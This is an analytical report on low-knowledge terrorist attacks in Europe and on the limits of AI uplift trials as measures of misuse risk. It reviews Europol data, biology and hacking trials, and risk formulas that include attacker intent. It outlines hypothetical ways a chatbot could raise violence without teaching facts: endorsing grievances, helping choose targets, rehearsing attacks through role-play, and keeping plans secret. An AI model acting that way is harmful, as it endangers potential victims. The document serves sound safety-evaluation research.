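# Low-information attacks and the limits of knowledge uplift as a measure of AI misuse risk

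## Attacks that need little technical knowledge

A low-information attack is one whose method nearly any adult already knows or can learn in minutes, such as stabbing someone or driving a car into a crowd. These attacks make up a large part of terrorism in Europe. Companies' misuse tests for artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots are poorly suited to them, because the tests mostly measure whether a model gives people knowledge or skill they lacked, and these attackers have little left to learn.

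This category has no clear boundary. Stabbings are at the simple end because edged weapons require minimal expertise, planning or logistical support (Alruqi, 2026, *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*).

Building a conventional bomb takes a moderate amount of technical knowledge. The maker has to follow a procedure, obtain materials and produce a working device. Manuals exist online, but each step can go wrong or attract notice. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026*, an annual survey by the EU police agency Europol, describes two young men in Belgium who in September 2025 tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure. They were discovered through their internet searches on how to do it.

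Biological weapons are at the other extreme, because even good written instructions leave most of the work undone. The would-be maker also needs tacit knowledge (the skill that comes only from doing laboratory work), a laboratory, the right materials and an organisation competent enough to run the project. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe these barriers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that sought biological weapons and had many scientists and engineers among its members, but achieved only limited weaponisation.

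Shootings are harder to classify because access to guns varies. A shooting is among the simpler attacks if the person can buy a gun legally. In places that restrict guns, the obstacle is getting one, and a chatbot's explanations do little to help with that.

### Intent and capability

An attack requires both intent and capability. Intent is the wish to do harm and the willingness to act on it. Capability is the knowledge, skill, materials, money and access needed to carry out the attack. Very few people are capable of an attack with a biological weapon, so it makes sense to watch closely anything that might spread that capability. Nearly every adult is already capable of a stabbing, so the number of stabbings depends mostly on how many people form the intent and keep it.

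In *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?*, the sociologist Charles Kurzman (2011) asked why, if every car is a potential weapon, so few people use one. In March 2006 a recent graduate of the University of North Carolina had driven a rented car through a crowd of students near Kurzman's office, injuring nine people and killing none. The driver had first wanted a handgun, but gave up on the permit when he found that he needed three friends to vouch for his character. Kurzman observed that car bombs take a fair bit of skill, while driving into people takes very little. By his calculation, global Islamist terrorist movements had recruited fewer than 1 in 100,000 Muslims since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The explanations he offered concern intent: most Muslims oppose violence against civilians, much of the apparent sympathy for militants is shallow, and the militant movements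 compete with one another for the few who are serious.

Jenkins and Butterworth (2025), in *Update on Vehicle Rammings*, give a different answer to the same question, using far more cases. Of the 350 attackers in their database of vehicle attacks, 96 died, or about 27 percent. They compare this with airline hijacking. No hijacker died in the 112 hijackings of 1968 and 1969. In 1972, 21 of 120 hijackers died, and hijackings then fell steeply, though tighter airport security contributed to the fall. On this account, the risk of dying deters people. It probably does deter some, but it can hardly be the main restraint on those who expect to die or are too disturbed to weigh the risk. Jenkins and Butterworth attribute most vehicle attacks to mental disturbance, as described in press reports.

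Capability still matters. Europol reports that jihadists in the EU continued to discuss complex methods in 2025, but that a lack of experience or contacts limited their ambitions. Some of the people who used a knife may well have wanted to use a bomb. A chatbot that taught bomb-making well could turn a few stabbings into worse attacks, which is a good reason to test for that ability. But such a test doesn't measure any change in the number of people willing to carry out a stabbing.

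### The record in Europe

Ten EU member states reported 45 terrorist attacks to Europol for 2025, down from 58 attacks in 14 states the year before. Attackers completed 22 of the 45 and failed in three, and the authorities foiled the other 20. Stabbing was the most common method. In the table below, the totals by method are Europol's, and the counts of completed attacks are sums of the figures in its chapters on each ideology.

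| Method | Attacks in 2025 | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stabbing | 15 | 9 |
| Bombing | 11 | 3 |
| Arson | 7 | 6 |
| Shooting | 5 | 1 |
| Damage to property | 2 | 2 |
| Vehicle ramming | 1 | 1 |
| Not specified | 4 | 0 |
| All methods | 45 | 22 |

Most stabbings were carried out, unlike most bombings. Left-wing or anarchist attackers in Italy and Greece carried out the three completed bombings, which hurt nobody. The numbers are small, and part of the difference is probably because bomb plots take time, which gives the police longer to find them. Still, the overwhelming majority of attacks that injured or killed people in the EU that year required no technical learning. The 22 completed attacks killed six people in total.

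Twelve of the 22 attacks were carried out by lone actors, nine of whom used a blade. A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without accomplices, but many have friends, relatives or online acquaintances who know something about the attack beforehand.

Europol also counts only what member states classify as terrorism. In December 2024 a man drove into the Christmas market in Magdeburg, Germany, and killed six people, according to Jenkins and Butterworth. Europol counts five deaths from terrorism in the whole EU that year, so Magdeburg cannot be included. Its 2025 figures include only one ramming, in Munich, so they also leave out the car attack in Mannheim that March, which killed two. The legal label matters little when asking what a chatbot might contribute to an attack. The wider term is targeted violence, in which the attacker chooses a person, group or place beforehand, whether or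 not the motive is political. It includes attacks by school shooters and people with a private grudge as well as terrorists.

CSIS reports that more than four in five terrorist attacks worldwide over the past decade involved a gun or some kind of bomb, compared with 16 of Europol's 45. The global figure includes attacks by armed groups fighting in places such as the Sahel and Pakistan. These groups have weapons, training and people who know how to build things, so the figure doesn't measure how many attacks need little knowledge. It does show that terrorists rarely use unfamiliar methods.

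Byman and Subrahmanian attribute this conservatism mainly to the consequences of failure. A new type of bomb that does not go off wastes scarce money and time and embarrasses the group. Testing it first would help but would expose the people involved to surveillance and informers. Most groups have few members with scientific or engineering training, and the old methods already produce the fear and publicity they want. A lone attacker has no organisation to embarrass, but the other reasons apply at least as strongly to someone who has one chance and nobody to ask. Untrained people often fail anyway, through stress, inexperience or muddled logistics. CSIS expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to remove those problems.

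### How many people simple attacks kill

Simple methods can kill on a scale that most people associate with bombs. On 14 July 2016 a man drove a truck through the Bastille Day crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. He drove alone, but calling him a "lone" attacker could mislead, because in December 2022 a French court found eight people guilty of crimes connected with the attack. The main defendant was a friend of the driver, according to DW's *All defendants convicted in Nice truck attack terror trial* (2022). At the railway station in Kunming, China, in 2014, a group armed with blades killed 33 people and wounded 143. In 2017 a gunman killed 60 people at the Harvest Festival, a concert in the United States, according to *Terrorist Attacks against Concerts and Festivals*, a review of 146 incidents.

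These cases are far from typical. Across the concert and festival attacks in the same review, the median number of deaths was one. Jenkins and Butterworth count 270 vehicle attacks worldwide since 2013, with an average of 1.8 deaths each, and the Nice attack alone accounts for more than a sixth of those deaths. In the United States, 85 such attacks killed 56 people. The best figures for blades are Alruqi's, drawn from 2,616 terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2020. The median attack killed or wounded one person. The 109 attacks by identified lone actors killed 113 people and wounded 336, though those totals may include some of the attackers.

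Most simple attacks kill one person or nobody, and a very few kill dozens. A single successful biological attack could in principle kill far more people than every stabbing in Europe for decades, which is the best argument for putting most of the effort in testing AI models into biological risks. But there is also a case for testing for low-information attacks, because they happen every month and each additional attempt could be as deadly as the one in Nice. Anything that made even a few more people willing to try would lead to more deaths, even if those people learned nothing new.

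### Who carries them out

The people behind such attacks have changed, at least in Europe. *The New Grey Zone* (Neumann, 2026) identifies six trends since the Madrid and London bombings of 2004 and 2005, when researchers assumed that terrorism was the work of groups. Neumann considers the most important trend to be the move online of radicalisation, the process by which a person comes to accept and support political violence. The others are the rise of lone actors, more frequent mental health problems among suspects, home-made mixtures of ideologies, the growing involvement of minors, and a faster progression from first interest to action.

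The evidence for these trends varies in strength, and is very good for lone actors. Neumann writes that for several years in the 2020s they carried out practically all the major completed attacks in the EU, usually by simple means and with fewer deaths on average than group attacks. Vision of Humanity's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but western fatalities surge*, which summarises the Global Terrorism Index for 2026, puts lone actors' share of fatal attacks in the West since 2021 at 93 percent. This is a Western pattern, though. In Alruqi's data, lone actors account for only 8 percent of the world's terrorist blade attacks between 2014 and 2020, and three quarters of the lone-actor cases were in Western Europe or North America.

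Neumann cites a study by Emily Corner and Paul Gill in which lone actors were more than thirteen times as likely as members of terrorist groups to have an identifiable mental health problem. He adds that the great majority of people with such problems never become involved in terrorism, and that illness alone does not explain an attack.

Terrorism suspects are getting younger, but the trend is easy to overstate. Of the 486 people whom European police arrested for terrorist offences in 2025, 130 were 18 or younger, and the youngest was 12. In some countries, according to Neumann, young people are now the majority of those arrested over attempted or completed attacks. Yet the average age in Europol's arrest figures was 27, the same average that Edwin Bakker found among European jihadists in 2006, although Europol's figure also covers separatists, who tend to be much older. So far, minors have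 appeared much less often in completed attacks than in arrests and foiled plots, and all nine completed jihadist attacks of 2025 appear to have been by adult men.

Neumann calls the last trend, faster radicalisation, the least well supported. No sound study has measured whether the process has become shorter. His evidence is the testimony of police and intelligence officers in six European countries, who independently told him that radicalisation used to take many months but now often takes weeks, particularly when it happens online and the person is very young. Their impressions may be skewed, because they see only the cases that reach them and fast ones are memorable. If they are right, the people around a would-be attacker have less time to notice anything.

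The typical attacker in Neumann's account is isolated from any organisation, spends a lot of time online, has personal troubles as well as political ideas, and uses a weapon that needs no instruction. If lack of knowledge is not what holds most potential attackers back, a chatbot might still affect whatever does. CSIS suspects that AI's most socially significant effect on terrorism will be in radicalisation and personal reinforcement, but warns that most isolated people never become violent and that exposure to extremist material rarely produces violence by itself.

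A chatbot might make an attack more likely or worse through five non-informational channels, meaning ways other than supplying facts or skills the attacker lacked. The first is motivation, since replies that endorse a grievance could strengthen it or make violence seem justified. Conversation could also help a person with unfocused anger settle on a target. It could raise the confidence of someone who has the idea and the means but doubts that they can go through with it. Repeatedly going over an attack as a story or role-play could serve as rehearsal and make the real thing feel familiar. Finally, a chatbot could help keep a plan secret if the attacker confides only in it, because a friend or relative who might have raised the alarm never hears of the plan.

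## What knowledge uplift means and how it is measured

Knowledge uplift is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task beyond what they could do with other available tools. The same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers randomly split people into two groups, give the model to one, and compare how many succeed in each.

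Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it. Uplift can be measured as the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀. If success rises from 2 percent to 6 percent, the difference is four percentage points and the ratio is 3. A rise from 60 percent to 64 percent is also four points, but the ratio is only 1.07. Estimating harm requires the difference, because it gives the expected number of extra successes per hundred people who try. The ratio can look alarming even when nearly everyone still fails. Some studies instead report an odds ratio, which divides the odds of success with the model, p₁ / (1 − p₁), by the odds without it, p₀ / (1 − p₀). The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, but overstates it when success is common.

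*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting meanings of "uplift". The research organisation RAND has used the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Security Institute has used it only for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. The word also implies a gain, although a trial may find none.

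### The choice of baseline

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gains from AI over using search engines, open documents and ordinary software. This comparison was easy to set up a few years ago, but search engines now display AI-written answers, so researchers who want an internet-only group have to block them. Blocking them roughly restores the internet as it was before chatbots, which is the right baseline for measuring how much AI as a whole has added.

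A company about to release a model may ask the narrower question of how much the model adds to what people can already get. Reflection AI, which makes models that anyone can download, took this approach in a small trial. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who had Beam with novices who had another AI model, Kimi K3, and reports no material uplift. Both models could still be far more helpful than a search engine.

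Small increases also compound. If each of five successive models raised the success rate by 20% over the one before, each comparison would show a modest increase, but the fifth model's users would succeed about two and a half times as often as people with the original tools. The narrower baseline is realistic for judging a single product, because someone planning an attack today can probably switch to another chatbot if one refuses, but it is a poor measure of whether chatbots in general have made attacks easier.

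### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and results of the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using chatbots. It then randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.

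Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to work out the procedures themselves and pick the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The table shows the results for each task as both a difference and a ratio.

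| Task | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | +4.2 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | +13.6 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus | +6.3 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | −1.4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

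Every interval includes 1, so chance could explain any of these results. The result for growing cells came closest to ruling out chance. In that task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner.

The AI group did make more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final step of assembling DNA. In a pooled analysis added after the planned ones, the researchers estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These figures suggest that AI probably helps modestly and is unlikely to triple the success rate.

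The trial also had low statistical power for its size. Its designers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models may have helped so little because the novices lacked tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation because videos can show physical technique. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports another cause, which a team from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio found by reviewing the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

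In the original analysis of the DNA task, 56 people in the AI group were recorded as requesting the correct materials, and 12 of them (21 percent) finished. A reanalysis found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work itself may have been as high as 12 in 29, or 41 percent. This is an upper estimate, because people who chose the wrong materials might also have been less skilled in the lab.

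The models had often given bad advice on choosing materials, which requires no manual skill. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find greater uplift, and given their evidence, it is hard to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models.

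### Novices at a computer

Uplift was much larger when the whole task could be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without chatbots. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one task, either with chatbots or without.

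Chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a gain of about 12 points and a ratio of roughly 3.5. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 27.7 percent with chatbots and 5.1 percent without, while experts limited to the internet scored 22.2 percent. The models often did better alone than with a novice operating them, so the novices could have gotten more out of them.

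On one test the chatbots made no clear difference (53.4 percent with them and 58.2 percent without). The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which the task was based, and they suspect this removed most of what a chatbot could add. The result is only suggestive, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. Still, it is the result to expect from the definition of uplift when both groups already have the important information.

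*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work, so the larger figure should not be applied to laboratory work. A trial of computer hacking showed that uplift is not always large for digital tasks either.

The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run that trial between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, divided 157 participants about equally between a group with AI and a group without. Each participant worked on exercises from a complete attack, and the three attacks differed in difficulty. Almost nobody completed the harder two, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among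 novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Most estimates of AI's effect on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant.

Safeguards also affected this result. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40 percent of those participants needed three or more further attempts. The trial therefore measured the models together with some of their protections, whereas Active Site had turned off the safety classifiers.

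Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. The trial could not separate the two, so although it was designed to measure capability, it may also have measured an effect on motivation.

### How far to trust the trials

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two trials from 2024 found no significant uplift. A later trial reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These results are consistent with uplift increasing as models improve, but the trials differ too much in their tasks and participants to establish a trend.

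*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials or were running them. In its account, the basic difficulty is that the methods of medical trials assume a treatment that stays the same, whereas a chatbot may change partway through. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the Active Site trial, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the data collection of Zhang and colleagues. It is also hard to keep control groups from using AI. Four of the 76 participants in Active Site's internet group admitted to using it occasionally, although leaving them out changed none of the conclusions.

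*Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 rules for dealing with such problems. They include keeping the model version constant, checking whether the control group uses AI, and stating which people and tasks the result covers. The paper also sets a strict standard for new causal claims, a P value below 0.005. Active Site found only one significant difference in success rates, and it does not meet this standard. Among people who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet group (P = 0.025).

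Good trials are also slow. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to prepare. Companies usually have at most a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The co-author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model.

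### What the trials hold fixed

In all three trials, the researchers chose the goal. This is sound design for measuring capability, because a difference in motivation between the groups would bias the comparison. It also means the results apply to people who are already trying to achieve such a goal.

The people in the trials had little in common with someone considering an attack. They had volunteered for a lawful exercise. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Most of the people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were staff on hourly pay, with no reward for right answers. No participant risked arrest or death, had to choose whom to hurt, or had to carry on after picturing the victims.

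Participants also did not have to hide their work from friends or relatives who might call the police. Active Site blocked email and messaging to prevent them from getting outside help. If a chatbot makes a plan easier to keep secret, comparing success rates under these conditions cannot measure that advantage.

A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Suppose that N people have a grievance that could lead to violence, a share a of them attempt an attack, and a share p of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is N × a × p. If AI changes a from a₀ to a₁ and p from p₀ to p₁, the number of attacks changes by a factor of

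(a₁ / a₀) × (p₁ / p₀).

An uplift trial estimates only the second ratio, because everyone in it has agreed to make the attempt. If chatbots doubled the share of people who attempted an attack but didn't change their success rate, there would be twice as many attacks and the trial would show no uplift. It would also not measure any benefit from chatbots talking people out of violence.

The two ratios are not fully independent. People seldom attempt what they think is hopeless, so a model that makes a difficult attack seem feasible could raise both a and p. The early gains among RAND's novices may be a mild example.

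The trials did collect some data relevant to willingness. Dropout was almost identical in the Active Site trial, where 12 people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues also surveyed participants' general belief in their own abilities, their effort and their frustration. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, and the AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping. But people in that group were more likely to start the tasks.

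In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with chatbots reported more confidence at every check than those without, and they were often overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, their accuracy averaged about 45 percent, compared with roughly 35 percent for equally certain people without chatbots. The chatbot users' answers also expressed more frustration, so enjoying the work does not explain their extra confidence.

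These measurements show that researchers can track confidence and persistence during a trial with little extra effort. But the researchers tracked confidence in an answer and persistence at a task, and a person who is sure of a biology answer may still be unable to stab a stranger.

### Where the measure fits

Uplift is still a suitable measure for biological weapons, where lack of expertise is a real obstacle. Active Site gave its novices an equipped laboratory, all the supplies and eight weeks of paid time. Even so, only 6.6 percent of those without AI completed the core tasks, which were simpler than the real process. The METR article gives an increase of 15 percentage points as an example of what a future trial might find. Starting from 6.6 percent, that would more than triple the share of novices who could complete the tasks.

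Trials with people also correct mistakes that other tests would miss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes them from automated tests, which are easy to repeat but capture little of the back-and-forth between a user and a model. By early 2025, one OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would raise completion in the Active Site trial from 12 percent to 27 percent. Only a trial could have shown that they were wrong about both the baseline and the effect.

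Laboratory skill is also more practical to measure than willingness to attack. Researchers can test it safely with harmless materials, and the result is clear because the cells in a dish are either alive or dead at the end. They have no harmless substitute for the decision to kill someone. An ethics board that approved eight weeks of supervised laboratory work would be very unlikely to approve an experiment on whether a chatbot makes angry people more willing to attack.

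## Why knowledge uplift has a ceiling for simple attacks

Teaching people how to carry out an attack can enable only those who don't already know. Nearly everyone willing to stab someone knows how, so even perfect instruction would add few attackers. A simple model puts this in numbers:

H = N × q × c × (1 − d) × s

- H is the expected harm over some period, such as a year.
- N is the number of people seriously considering an attack.
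- q is the share of them who would go ahead if they were able to.
- c is the share of those willing people who know enough to do it.
- d is the share of those attackers who fail or whom somebody stops.
- s is the average harm per completed attack, such as the number of people killed or wounded.

The earlier formula for uplift trials used a single success rate, p. This model roughly splits p into c, which teaching can change, and 1 − d, which depends partly on the police.

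Because c is a share, it cannot exceed 1. If better knowledge changes only c, then perfect knowledge can multiply harm by at most 1/c, whatever the values of the other four factors. For a low-information attack, c is already close to 1, so this maximum is only slightly above 1. It is plausible that knives and cars fit this description, but their values of c are assumed, not measured. The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that knowledge changes only c.

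### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people are seriously considering an attack and 1 percent of them would go ahead, which makes 100 willing people. If 95 percent of those know enough, there are 95 attackers. On average, half of them fail or get caught, leaving 47.5 completed attacks. With three people harmed in each, H is 142.5.

If all 100 willing people knew enough, H would rise by about 5 percent, to 150. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.012 would add only 20 willing people out of the 10,000, but H would rise by 20 percent, to 171. Lowering d from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise H by the same amount.

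The table compares this with a difficult weapon for which c is 0.001. The other starting values are the same to make the comparison easy, although a real weapon of this kind would have a very different s.

| Change | H for a simple attack (c = 0.95) | H for a difficult weapon (c = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142.5 | 0.15 |
| c rises to 1 | 150 | 150 |
| q rises from 0.01 to 0.012 | 171 | 0.18 |
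| d falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 171 | 0.18 |

Perfect knowledge would multiply the harm from the difficult weapon by 1,000. The value of 0.001 is realistic for some weapons. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about 20 percent of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology could make an influenza virus, compared with 1 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.1 percent of others. These estimates are judgements informed by case studies and surveys of experts, who disagreed widely.

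Some of the other values also roughly match the European record. In Europol's figures for 2025, 51 percent of attacks failed or were foiled, and the completed ones killed or injured about four people each on average.

The value of q is much harder to check. Righetti's rough calculations suggest that between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 600,000 people with extreme beliefs act violently on them each year. The share should be higher among people already considering an attack, but there is no good estimate of how much higher.

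The ceiling depends on c but not on q, d or s. If only five in six willing people knew enough, perfect knowledge would increase harm by 20 percent, as much as the changes to q and d in the table. The argument therefore works well for a stabbing and gets weaker as the method gets harder.

The other factors have far more room to grow. In the example, q could in principle rise a hundredfold, 1 − d could double, and s has no fixed limit. But this is not evidence that AI increases any of them. Chatbots could also lower q by talking people out of violence. If they taught all the willing people everything they needed but persuaded five of the 100 to give up, H would still be 142.5.

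### When one factor changes another

The factors don't have to be independent to be multiplied, as long as each is a share of the people left after the previous step. For example, c has to be the share of willing people who know enough, which may differ from the share of the general public who do. Dependence between the factors becomes a problem when someone raises c and assumes that q, d and s stay the same.

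Someone who needs a chatbot's instructions for a stabbing is also probably less competent than other attackers and easier to stop. If so, perfect knowledge would add even less than 5 percent. Righetti describes a similar selection effect in laboratory work, but in the opposite direction. Anyone who manages to make a virus is probably unusually capable, and so is more likely than average to overcome the practical obstacles that follow.

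The more serious objection is that knowledge could raise q by making success seem possible. Righetti compares a person who expects a biological weapon to take a year and have a 1 percent chance of working with one who expects it to take three months and have a 20 percent chance. The second person seems more likely to try. Therefore, in a scenario where AI makes many more people capable of producing a virus, Righetti also doubles the share of non-experts who would try. Among people with science degrees, the share rises from 0.03 to 0.06 per million each year. Both doubling the share and leaving it unchanged are guesses.

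Changes in ability and willingness reinforce each other. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the laboratory success rate of science graduates rises, to about 10 percent. They stay below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who make an attempt rises, to one per million. If both rise to those levels, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Research on terrorists' decisions supports some link between expected success and willingness to attack. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller (2015), in *In the Opponent's Shoes*, reviewed the assumptions behind counterterrorism models. They found evidence that terrorists weigh cost, risk, time and the likelihood of success, and that they quickly change targets when security tightens. They also criticised the common assumption that attackers judge their chances objectively. If they are right, q depends on what a person believes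 about the attack, and a chatbot that made someone overconfident could raise q without teaching them anything true. But their review treats a terrorist organisation as a single decision-maker, so its findings apply less well to an isolated person with a knife.

For simple attacks, more knowledge probably does little to make people more willing to act. Few people hold back from a stabbing because they doubt that a knife works. People may doubt that they could bring themselves to do it, but more facts about knives would not remove that doubt.

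Knowledge can also affect d, because learning a difficult method leaves traces. The two young men in Belgium who tried to make explosives were caught through their searches for instructions, whereas someone planning a stabbing has little to look up. This may be one reason bomb plots fail more often than stabbings. A chatbot that taught bomb-making without attracting attention would raise c and lower d, but it would help a knife attacker much less.

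### Worse attacks and harder methods

The model treats knowledge as something a person either has or lacks, but two people who both know how to carry out an attack may do very different amounts of harm. The driver at the University of North Carolina planned to kill as many students as possible, according to *The Missing Martyrs* (Kurzman, 2011), but killed nobody, unlike the driver in Nice.

Tactical advice might therefore raise s even when c is already 1. In the example, an increase from 3 to 3.6 casualties per attack would raise H to 171, and the limit of 1/c would not apply. A test that recorded only whether people could complete the task would not detect this change.

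It is unclear how much of the variation in harm comes from knowledge, because crowd size, police response time and luck also matter. Europol links simple methods to a lack of experience or guidance, but that is only indirect evidence that advice would make a stabbing deadlier.

People might also use new knowledge to switch methods. The ceiling of 1/c applies to one method at a time, so it does not cover someone who would have used a knife but learns to build a bomb. Suppose five of the 95 attackers in the example switched to bombs, three in 11 of their attacks succeeded, as in Europol's figures, and each success harmed 30 people. Those five would cause about 41 casualties instead of 7.5, raising total harm by 23 percent. The figure of 30 is invented, and the bombings completed in 2025 hurt nobody, but the example shows that a few people switching methods could matter more than the ceiling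 for knives suggests.

### Risk models that include intent

Published models of AI misuse differ on whether AI can change the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to estimate the risk that someone uses a chatbot to make a pandemic pathogen. Experts estimate how many attempts there would be, how long people would spend on them and how likely they would be to succeed with and without the chatbot. The calculation assumes a fixed number of attempts each year, so a more helpful chatbot can make an attempt more likely to succeed but can't persuade more people to try. For stabbings, this assumption would leave out most of what a chatbot could change, which is the number of attempts.

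In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) let the number of attackers vary. They multiply it by the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability of success and the damage from each success, estimating all four first without AI and then with it. They argue that tests of a model's capabilities often miss how attackers behave, and they intend the method to cover biological weapons and harmful manipulation as well as hacking.

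In the fullest application so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts provided estimates for one kind, and language models simulating experts provided estimates for all nine. The AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. The largest contributor to the increase varied between cases, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, which seems right given how many came from simulated experts.

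Their method of dividing responsibility among the factors is also useful for simple attacks. In a model that multiplies its factors, each one's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio by which it grew. Suppose AI raised c from 0.95 to 1 and q from 0.01 to 0.012 in the worked example. Harm would rise by 26 percent, to 180. Knowledge would account for about 22 percent of the increase and willingness for 78 percent.

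The human experts in the hacking study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, than about probabilities. The researchers suggest that this may be because a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far apart estimates can be. Anyone modelling stabbings would face the same difficulty, because the number of willing people matters most and has no such limit. Righetti expects uncertainty about intent to be harder to reduce than uncertainty about the other factors, although governments may have private information that would help.

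GovAI, the research organisation that employs Righetti, also models willingness separately. Its *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides the risk into the attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. Like the other models, it deals with an attack method that takes considerable expertise. These models show that intent can be included, but none of them estimates how AI might affect the number of stabbings or vehicle attacks.

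### Is capability or motivation the main constraint?

Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that capability has historically constrained mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, because planning and carrying out an attack takes specialised knowledge and wanting to cause mass harm does not. Klempner, who works at the AI safety company Alice, is mainly concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and explosives. Manuals for some of these have long circulated, but they don't explain why a particular attempt failed. Klempner thinks an AI model may be able to, and that it could act as a partner and mentor to someone working alone.

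The argument depends heavily on attrition. According to Klempner, about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. Failures add to that effort, so a model that prevents them keeps some people from quitting.

Righetti uses the same pattern as a rough approximation. Righetti estimates that 32 percent of those willing to spend one month on a biological weapon would continue for three months, 16 percent for six, 8 percent for 12 and 4 percent for 24. The share who last t months is about 1/t. If AI cut a year's work to six months, about twice as many people would last long enough to finish.

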